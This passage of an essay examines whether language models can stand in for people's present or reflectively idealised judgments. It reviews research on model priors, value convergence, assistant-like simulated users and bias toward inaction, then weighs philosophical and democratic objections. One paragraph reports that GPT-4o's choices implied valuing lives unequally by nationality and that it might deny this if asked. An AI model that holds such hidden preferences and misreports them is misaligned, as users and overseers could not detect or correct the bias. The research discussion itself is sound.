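The error is also likely to be larger. Even a long interview records little about what Maya would conclude after a month of thought, so w might fall from 0.9 to 0.3 when the model is prompted to answer as a wiser Maya. The answer would then fall from 7.5 to 4.5. In this example, the drop comes entirely from giving the prior more weight, though it looks like moral growth. The word "wiser" may also lead the model to use its own idea of wisdom.

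*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) offers some evidence of what that idea contains. Six models repeatedly revised the prompts that guided them, in nine runs each. For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs. They were there from the first revision, and later revisions added more about adaptability, safety and care. The evidence is indirect because the models were improving themselves, not a simulated person. But a model with a ready-made ideal of improvement could easily apply it to Maya, whose own ideal might be loyalty or piety. Curiosity also beat discipline in the moral-graph trial, where GPT-4 wrote the stories.

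### Taking the personal data away

Researchers noticed the influence of models' priors early. Jang and colleagues cite two studies. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models' opinions did not match those of American demographic groups. Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) found that simulated partisans drifted towards the underlying model's position regardless of their persona.

Jang and colleagues measured the prior in a current model, GPT-6-sol, by removing personal data step by step. They started with 640 invented Korean citizens, each with a written life story, and had the model choose between two positions on eight policy questions. They then kept only four demographic facts, then only the statement that the respondent was a Korean citizen, and finally nothing. The table gives the percentage choosing the first position on four of the questions.

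| Question | Full profile | Demographics | "Korean citizen" | No persona | Real survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate strategy | 97 | 89 | 19 | 1 | 70 |
| Climate technology | 12 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| Work and family | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Housing | 98 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 53 |
| Average gap from survey, all eight questions | 31 | 30 | 39 | 41 | – |

The personal data made no difference on work and family. On climate strategy, it moved the model's answers from nearly unanimous on one side to nearly unanimous on the other. The formula is too simple for this case because a profile adds evidence about a person and also brings in the model's assumptions about what people with that profile think. Those assumptions can be as uniform as the model's own opinion.

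The good match on housing without a persona is probably an accident. Those prompts differed only in the order of the two positions, and the researchers used a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable. A result of 49% therefore suggests that the model mostly chose based on the order.

The profiles also failed to distinguish individuals. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options on the original questionnaire 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real respondents. Where real demographic groups differed, the agents matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Across all six models tested, matches ranged from 29 to 51, so no model matched the direction in a majority of comparisons. However, the agents were invented characters, and the results from two-hour interviews with real people show that richer data can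 raise w considerably, at least for ordinary survey questions.

### How similar are different models?

If every model had a different prior, a developer could average several models and hope that their errors would cancel out. Jiang, Chai and colleagues raised doubts about this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which studied open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 50 answers per request from each model and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, where a score near 1 means nearly identical meanings. For 79% of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and most of the metaphors compared time to a river.

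Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study compared its results only with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. Answers to the same request that express clearly different ideas already have a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study established how varied people's answers would be.

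Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each answer and found that reward models tracked the average rating less well where the raters disagreed. The signal used to train chatbots may therefore be least reliable on subjects where individual differences matter most, such as contested moral questions.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the values of ten models from 2024 and 2025, half American and half Chinese. The models answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. In each question, every option expressed a different value, such as security, achievement or benevolence. The study counted how often each model chose each of ten values and correlated these totals between models. Every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00. Among 47 Americans, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to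 0.98.

The contrast is striking but somewhat exaggerated. Each person answered about 107 questions and the models answered thousands, so chance affected people's totals much more. Two models could also disagree about many individual dilemmas and still have the same total for each value. Even so, a simulated public built from several of these models would probably have much less variety than its designers expected.

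Mazeika and colleagues found a similar convergence before they trained a model on their simulated assembly. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, and used the choices to estimate an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. If the difference equals the square root in the denominator, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. More capable models had preferences that fitted such a formula better, contained fewer loops and resembled one another more. Their political preferences also clustered together, which the researchers link to earlier findings of a left-leaning bias.

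Some of the values would alarm most users. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. The exact ratio deserves caution because the researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to choices about different numbers of lives, and on such a curve a modest difference in utility becomes a large ratio. The bigger worry about using a model as a person's proxy is that a prior that appears only across thousands of choices could affect the person's simulated answers without anyone noticing it in a single conversation.

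### Simulated people who behave like assistants

A chatbot's priors include character traits as well as opinions. Developers train chatbots to be patient, cooperative and good at understanding requests, and they keep these traits when they play somebody else.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared real students in online maths tutoring with students simulated by a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Real students showed a misunderstanding in 21.5% of their messages and asked a clarifying question in 37.1%. Simulated students showed a misunderstanding in only 3.6% and asked a clarifying question in 75.1%. They behaved like unusually diligent students, even though the prompt told the model to act confused.

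A simulated Maya with these traits might follow every argument about farming and consider each objection with an open mind, while the real Maya might misunderstand one argument, resent another and stop there. The simulation would then overstate how much reflection changes her views, even if it started with exactly the right opinion.

Jeong and colleagues looked for the source of the problem in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They had the model reflect on the same 720 conversations once as the user and once as the assistant, then averaged the difference:

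v = average of (h_user − h_assistant),

where h is the activation at the start of each reflection. The resulting direction pointed away from traits such as cooperative and accommodating. In long simulated conversations, the activations moved steadily away from the user's side. This is a particular concern for simulated deliberation, because the participants may become more like assistants the longer they talk.

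### A preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave four chatbots and 285 Americans the same moral dilemmas and cooperation problems. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbots favoured inaction more strongly than people did, made more altruistic choices, and tended to answer "no" even when a logically equivalent question called for "yes".

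*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test built from pairs of scenarios. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend who can kill it humanely waits for instructions. The model decides whether the driver should ask the friend to do it. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects, and the model decides whether the driver should object. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first case and dead in the second, so it has favoured inaction rather than a particular outcome.

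Across 218 pairs, the rate at which eight models chose inaction both times ranged from 6% to 55%. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it also chose action both times in 23% of pairs, so it was still sensitive to the framing. Lee and colleagues had selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. On average, the models chose inaction both times in 30% of cases for these scenarios, compared with 17% for a random selection.

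Such a bias could decide a patient's care. A proxy for S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state, might favour continuing tube feeding because it had already begun, but decline to start it if it had not, so we would learn little about S from either answer.

The way a question is asked can create what looks like a moral view. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' judgments. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), a much larger study of ten recent models, separately varied the question, the order of the options and their labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when the wording changed from "approve" to "oppose", almost all of it due to the word "no" and its position. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased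 at −0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, regardless of what that verdict affirmed.

Free-text answers work better than yes-or-no questions. When the models stated their decisions in their own words and a second model classified them, two families of classifier agreed 99.3% of the time. The classified decisions also correlated well with ratings on a graded scale (typically 0.87). Anyone measuring a model prior should therefore not rely on a single yes-or-no question.

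### Tests for substitution

The formula suggests a way to estimate w. Suppose Maya's and Omar's real answers differ by four points, and a researcher has two models, one with a prior of 3 and the other with a prior of 7.

| | Maya, prior 3 | Maya, prior 7 | Omar, prior 3 | Omar, prior 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.9 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| w = 0.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

If the model stays the same and the person changes, the answer moves by w × 4, which is 3.6 points in the first row and 0.8 in the second. If the person stays the same and the model changes, it moves by (1 − w) × 4, which is 0.4 points in the first row and 3.2 in the second. A good proxy's answer should change a lot with the person and little with the model.

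*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes a test of the second kind, which ran the same simulated users on GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Several differences between users appeared on all three models, such as the one between users who wanted a comfortable home and users who wanted devices to run for less time. Reactions to a proposed breakfast stop on a car journey, however, depended on the model. Parts of the set-up also differed between the models, so not every discrepancy came from the prior.

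If two models have the same prior, their answers will agree even at w = 0, so swapping one for the other reveals nothing. The near-perfect correlations between models' values make this a serious limitation. One solution would be to fine-tune a copy of the model until it held the opposite view on the question, then run the same interviews through the original and the copy. If the reflective Maya opposed cheap chicken in one and defended it in the other, her reflection would have come mostly from the fine-tuning. Researchers should run this test on her present self too, because a proxy can have a high w for present answers and a low one for reflective answers.

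Removing the personal data, as Jang and colleagues did, measures the model's prior. Comparing answers with and without the data is most useful one question at a time, because an average can hide questions like the one on work and family, where the data had no effect.

Comparing a chatbot with its base model, the version that has only had pre-training, can show where a prior came from. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues found strong biases towards inaction and "no" in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. The base model had neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Training on people's opinions of good chatbot behaviour apparently introduced the biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped fine-tuning data between models and found that pre-training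 influenced the overall pattern of cognitive biases more than fine-tuning did. The two results are compatible, since fine-tuning could add a few strong biases to a pattern that pre-training mostly determines. Using a base model would therefore remove only some of the prior.

### What reduces the model's influence?

The most effective remedy so far is to give the model more relevant information about the person, especially their own first answer. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on three subjects, such as universal basic income, before and after they read comments from Reddit. Six models then simulated each person. None could reproduce people's starting opinions from demographic and personality data, and this data did not consistently improve predictions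 of their final opinions. When the models were given the real starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic bias in predicting the final one.

Part of this success came easily, because people often kept their first answer. The models still changed their answers too often, made changes that were too small, and tended towards neutral positions. Pohl and colleagues warn that a simulation may begin with accurate opinions and drift away from them over several rounds.

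Personal information also helped with assistant traits. Judges scored the simulated students from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real ones. Adding a profile of the student and the length of the student's messages raised the score from 2.57 to 3.50. Jeong and colleagues also tried steering, which adds the user direction to the model's activations as it writes. Steering alone raised the score only from 2.61 to 2.73. At full strength, it produced nearly realistic rates of misunderstanding, but far too much doubt and too many mistakes. Adding steering to a profile of the student's writing style lowered the score from 3.49 to 3.20, because it made individual students harder to tell apart. Other researchers train models on real users' messages, which may suit the purpose better than correcting an assistant.

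A system could also check whether it has the information it needs before it answers. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) collects questions from drama dialogue, such as "Would you form a band with me?", with notes on which relevant facts about the character are missing. A proxy trained to notice such gaps could ask Maya about animals instead of guessing, much as Yudkowsky wanted an uncertain AI to call a programmer.

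Prompts that encourage reflection have mixed effects. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, models chose double inaction less often when they reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle before answering. They chose it more often when they gave a first answer, argued against it and then answered again. The models seem to have used this extra reasoning to justify doing nothing, even though arguing against one's first opinion is a common way to think carefully. Stating a principle first also had a drawback, since some models switched to action in both versions. The principle a model states may also not be Maya's, so a proxy for her would need one that she had endorsed.

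Making answers more varied is easier than making them more personal. Schaeffer and colleagues increased the measured variety of a model's metaphors by rewording the request, for example by asking it to write as a poet known for startling images, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Retraining a model on a simulated assembly has a similar weakness, because it can replace one model's prior with another's.

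In principle, a researcher who knew w and the prior could simply subtract the prior:

evidence about the person = (answer − (1 − w) × prior) / w.

For the barely known Maya, this gives (4.0 − 0.8 × 3) / 0.2 = 8, which is correct. But the correction is least reliable for people the model knows little about, whose answers need the most correcting. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies every error by five, so if the model's answer varied by half a point between runs, the corrected answer would vary by 2.5 points.

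### Could the model's view be better than the person's?

Replacing Maya's view with the model's is clearly a mistake if the aim is to predict her present answer, but it may not be if the aim is to approximate her considered judgment. Suppose Maya would change her answer from 8 to 4 after learning how farms raise chickens and thinking about it for a month. The poorly informed simulation, which gave 4.0, would then match her considered judgment, and her first answer would be off by four points.

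This could happen for reasons other than luck. Models learn from philosophy, court judgments, religious writing, memoirs and many arguments between strangers. Some of the writers spent years on questions that Maya answered in ten seconds. Statisticians often improve an uncertain estimate about one person by moving it towards a sound general estimate, and a model's prior, learned from so much human thought, might serve as that general estimate.

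Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the models' average value choices and those of their human participants, so the shared prior is at least not alien. Maier told Dolan about another study in which people rated models' advice as slightly more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. In *A moral Turing test*, participants preferred AI judgments more strongly in complex scenarios.

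None of this shows that the prior resembles what people would conclude on reflection. The correlation is with people's present choices, averaged over a group whose members differed widely. Raters may have been rewarding good writing, and participants in *A moral Turing test* agreed more with justifications they believed were human, regardless of who wrote them. Maier himself instead took his experiments as a warning not to rely uncritically on advice that merely sounds compelling.

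A direct test would record the model prior in advance, then let people learn and deliberate without AI, since chatbots can shift their users' views. Suppose the prior on a question is 3 and the population average is 6. If people who started at 8 moved to 6, they might be regressing to the mean or conforming to the majority. If they moved to 3, that would be much better evidence that the prior predicts where deliberation leads, especially if people who started at 1 also moved to 3 and a control group did neither. Researchers would need many such questions, with briefing materials checked by experts on both sides. They should also test whether adding a person's data improves the prediction of that person's final view. If it doesn't, the model may still give good moral advice, but it isn't approximating any particular person's volition.

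Existing comparisons give conflicting hints. The shifts in *DeliberationBench* tended to follow those of real deliberative polls, as one would expect if a model's view resembled informed opinion. The South Korean simulations ended on the opposite side from the real panel, which suggests that it doesn't.

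## Why should a proxy's verdict count?

Suppose a proxy could predict people's considered judgments perfectly. It predicts that Maya would rate buying cheap chicken 4 out of 10 after spending a month learning about farms and thinking it over. Today she rates it 8, and after reading the prediction she buys the chicken anyway. Even though the prediction is correct, it is unclear whether she has made a mistake. Anyone who thinks she has must explain why the opinion of a hypothetical, better-informed Maya should count for more than her actual opinion.

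### Why idealise anyone's wishes?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) raises a problem for philosophers who believe that things are good for people because people want them. Basing what is good for Maya on her actual wishes reflects her own point of view but gives absurd results, since people often want things that make them miserable. Using the wishes she would have if she were informed gives better results, but philosophers need a reason for the change beyond those results. Otherwise they are just adjusting the idealisation until it produces answers they already believed.

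One possible reason is that people idealise all the time. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they find out more and try to imagine it vividly. Enoch replied that this habit makes most sense if people assume there are independent facts about value to discover. But he conceded that his argument does not refute philosophers who admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer informed desire as the best replacement. As Sobel points out, several leading defenders of idealisation, including Railton, had presented their theories in this way.

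People who build proxies face the same problem. A developer who rewrites the prompt for a "wiser Maya" until the answers sound sensible is using their own morality as the standard. If independent moral facts exist, a proxy could have authority because its verdicts reliably match them. But then it need not resemble Maya, since a wise stranger would do just as well.

Sobel gives the best reply on behalf of idealisation. A desire based on false beliefs is, in a sense, not for the real thing. If Maya wants chicken while imagining hens in a green field, her desire is not really for the chicken in the shop. Better information also need not impose anything alien on people. Visitors ask locals which restaurants are good without feeling that the answer threatens their own tastes. Sobel adds that a fully informed adviser's wishes are so hard to work out that anyone trying to rig the results would be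 unlikely to choose one. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply is a strong reason to correct factual mistakes, but it doesn't support every improvement. If Maya knows exactly how the birds live and still puts convenience first, she has no false belief to correct. Overruling her would need another justification, such as her own wish to care less about convenience.

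### Choosing the idealisation

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that choosing which improvements to make in idealising a person is itself a value judgment. This is hardly a problem for an imaginary robot whose code contains the goal of making paperclips, because its builders could make it cleverer without changing the goal. People's values, however, are mixed up with their beliefs and habits. Idealisation is supposed to turn this mixture into a definite set of values, so nobody can check the procedure by asking whether it preserved the original values.

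He imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn them into an egoist, though the novel contains no false statements or faulty logic. Today the altruist would call this change brainwashing, but after reading the novel they would say it had opened their eyes. Anyone defining this person's ideal self has to decide whether that self has read the book.

Requiring full information mainly corrects mistakes about how to get what one wants. A person torn between two things they value for their own sake could know everything and still be torn. Also requiring empathy, a calm mood or freedom from bias would narrow the possible results, but each of these additions is a moral choice, while requiring full information seems neutral.

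Another approach is to follow the person's own ideals, as Yudkowsky did with "more the people we wished we were". But people can be just as conflicted about who they wish to be. This approach also automatically puts people's wishes about their desires above the desires themselves, and it doesn't allow for someone being mistaken about the procedure they prefer.

Asking which procedure the person would choose after idealisation is circular. Carlsmith also thinks bad procedures could easily pass this test, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

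Even a perfect proxy could not determine which verdict should count. It might correctly predict that Maya would answer 3 after a month of reading about farms and 7 after a month of working on one, but she would still need a reason to prefer the reading or the work as the basis for her answer.

Different procedures may still agree on a great deal. Carlsmith accepts that none of his plausible ideal selves would devote his resources to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about much else. A commenter on the essay defended idealisation as a rule of thumb, applied in small steps, with the self at each step approving the next. Carlsmith agreed that a version of himself reached this cautiously would deserve some deference. A proxy's verdict should therefore carry more weight when many reasonable procedures support it. Procedures seem more likely to agree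 on what to avoid than on what to pursue, which fits Yudkowsky's greater trust in warnings.

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are possible advisers, and that each person must choose which of them to trust. When a friend worried that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self: "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." This view protects Maya's freedom but makes it harder to explain how she could ever choose wrongly. Carlsmith thinks such choices can be more than arbitrary, though he admits he has no worked-out account of how.

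### Who makes the decision

Collective decisions raise a further problem, because people care who makes them as well as what is decided. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, identify three democratic goods that matter for their own sake. Citizens have an equal say, they authorise the people who hold power and can call them to account, and they exercise civic virtue by taking part. Democracy is also useful because it gives losers a reason to accept defeat, lets people change one another's minds, and draws on knowledge that no small group has.

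Lazar and Manuali object to digital representatives even if the models are accurate. They acknowledge that politicians often represent voters badly, and that a faithful model of each voter might bring some benefits of direct democracy with little effort. But they argue that people don't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to a machine, and that many of these systems treat people's preferences as fixed. A simulated discussion might correct the second problem, but the citizens themselves would still not have engaged with anyone they disagree with. Lazar and Manuali think that changing one's views through such an encounter is valuable in itself, beyond any improvement in the views.

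Lazar and Manuali also worry about the losing side. Anyone can understand a majority vote and see that they lost. If a language model produces the decision, the losers cannot inspect how the model reached it or rule out bias and tampering. High stakes would also give people a strong incentive to tamper. Lazar and Manuali conclude that procedures for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and they doubt that language models will ever meet these requirements.

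Accuracy alone does not answer this objection, because the losers would also need good reason to believe that the model was accurate. The objection is weaker when people vote on text that a model has written. For example, anyone could check the tally of a Habermas Machine group's final rankings, although a model chose which statements the group saw.

Predicting consent also differs from obtaining it. Even if a model predicts with complete confidence that Maya would sign a contract, she has not signed it. Similarly, an election gives a government authority because citizens actually vote, and a perfect forecast of their votes would not give it that authority.

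Lazar and Manuali see a better role for models in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, argue and hold leaders to account. Models could moderate discussions, reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism, and translate or simplify official information. They might also summarise responses to public consultations, once researchers have better tests of whether a summary misses rare but important points. Lazar and Manuali would hold models to a higher standard than human summarisers, because one model can repeat the same bias everywhere, while the biases of different people partly cancel out. This supporting role also has risks, since even chatbots told to stay neutral have temporarily shifted people's values.

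### When no assembly could meet

These losses matter most when a democratic procedure is a real alternative. Leike wanted simulations for questions that no assembly would consider. At $300,000 each, real mini-publics on 1,000 questions about chatbot behaviour would cost $300 million. No company is likely to pay that, so a few employees would decide instead, or the model's default behaviour would stand. Since the public would have had no say in those decisions anyway, simulation would not take one away. Lazar and Manuali themselves think equality and authorisation matter much less for a chatbot's conversational habits than for the coercive power of a state.

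Some assemblies cannot be held, however much money is available. People who will be born in 2100 cannot attend one today, and an emergency may end before an assembly could meet. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that the patients would consent, which is reasonable because nobody can ask them. The same reasoning supports using a proxy for an absent public, but only while the public cannot be asked.

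Cheap approximations could also displace real assemblies, because an official who can get a simulated verdict for a dollar may see a real assembly as a waste of money, even where one could easily meet. A company could instead use simulations to choose questions for real assemblies, starting with those where the simulated verdict goes against the company's own view. If it relies on a simulation alone, it should call the result its own decision, informed by a forecast, because calling it the public's decision would let the company avoid responsibility.

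### A floor that wishes cannot override

If neither present nor extrapolated wishes have automatic authority, developers might set certain standards that neither can override. Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose this in their position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They reject people's expressed preferences as a target, partly because people tend to reward flattery over correction and some harmful values are very common. About 30% of adults worldwide, for example, believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Like CEV, their proposal uses an idealised target, but it would not give even idealised wishes final authority.

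One proposal is that an AI should meet a floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the objective, and the other three are constraints on how the AI may pursue it, so no benefit is large enough to justify breaking them. If every useful answer would break one, the AI should refuse. Above the floor, it can adapt to people's different values, for example about economic growth and conservation.

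The floor and CEV could conflict over well-meant lies. Patients may follow a treatment more reliably if a doctor exaggerates its benefits. If humanity's extrapolated volition approved of such exaggeration, an AI following CEV would exaggerate. An AI following the floor could choose its emphasis carefully but could not say anything it believed to be false.

Kazeev and Phan argue that the floor concerns means rather than ends, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with true beliefs, competent help, honest partners and predictable rules. They compare these to Rawls's primary goods, which people want whatever their other goals. They also point out that "knew more" and "thought faster" presuppose accuracy and competence, which developers can test now.

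The argument works best for accuracy, because a claim about how farms raise chickens is true or false regardless of what Maya wants. Competence depends more on people's wishes, since someone has to define success. For example, a plan for a child's education might aim at high earnings, independence or civic cohesion, and Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user.

The argument fails for honesty in the case where the floor and CEV differ. If honesty matters because it helps people achieve their goals, there is no reason to be honest when fully informed people would prefer the lie. One could reply that deception wrongs people even when they benefit, but that is a substantive moral judgment. One could also reply that an AI permitted to lie would misjudge cases and lose people's trust. This is a good reason to constrain a fallible proxy, but an accurate extrapolation would already have accounted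 for those harms.

Lawfulness is harder still to separate from moral judgment. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law as the predictable and impersonal application of rules, which researchers can measure without approving of the rules. But a government can apply an unjust law predictably. By the paper's figures, 67 countries criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex. Kazeev and Phan also expect their commitments to stop an AI from endorsing caste segregation. Yet an AI could competently, honestly and legally help parents find their child a spouse within their own caste. Ruling that out seems to require a commitment to equality, which is not part of the floor.

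Kazeev and Phan grant that their preference for external standards belongs to a particular tradition. The floor can keep people's wishes from settling questions of fact, but giving it priority over considered wishes assumes an answer to the question of authority. They do propose publishing each version of the floor with its reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it.

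### Four uses of a proxy

A proxy needs more authority the harder it is for people to escape its verdict.

| Use | Consent | Explanation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The person agrees to the use of their data and wants the advice | The improvements the proxy assumed, with reasons the person can check | The person can ignore it |
| Default | People get notice and can easily opt out | What the default is, why it applies and what else is available | A human can change it quickly, before any harm becomes permanent |
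| Training target | Contributors agree to the use of their data, and the public has a say in the procedure | Whose views count, how developers idealise them and what happens to disagreement | Objections can change the target and lead to retraining |
| Binding decision | The people it binds authorise it in advance and can withdraw | Enough detail for the losing side to check the result | People with the power to overturn it consider the case afresh |

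Advice fits Carlsmith's view best, because Maya still makes the choice. But its wording affects how easily she can disagree. If an app tells her that her wiser self disapproves, disagreeing sounds like admitting she is foolish. She can more easily question a prediction of what she would think after a month of reading about farms, because she can ask why that particular month should count.

A default has more influence because many people never change it. If a shopping app replaced the cheap chicken in Maya's usual order, her silence might mean she agreed or hadn't noticed. An unconscious patient cannot opt out, so if a default were based on a patient preference predictor, a relative or someone else would need the power to object.

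A training target can affect millions of conversations, and most users will never know which answers it changed, even though it may seem less intrusive than a decision about one person. Asking every user for consent is impractical. A button for objecting to a single answer, like the one Leike imagined, would not be enough unless many similar complaints could also lead developers to revise the target.

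Binding decisions require actual consent, however accurate the proxy is. A developer cannot replace that consent by arguing that a reflective Maya would accept the proxy's authority, or that well-informed citizens would vote for it, because the argument relies on the proxy's own verdict. This is like using a brainwashed person's approval to justify the brainwashing. Maya could give real consent by naming a proxy in an advance directive to make certain medical decisions if she lost the capacity to make them herself. A legislature could delegate a narrow set of decisions by law, although Lazar and Manuali would probably object even to that. In either case, running the same model again would not be a real appeal. The people who hear the appeal must be free to overrule the proxy even if they find that it predicted correctly.
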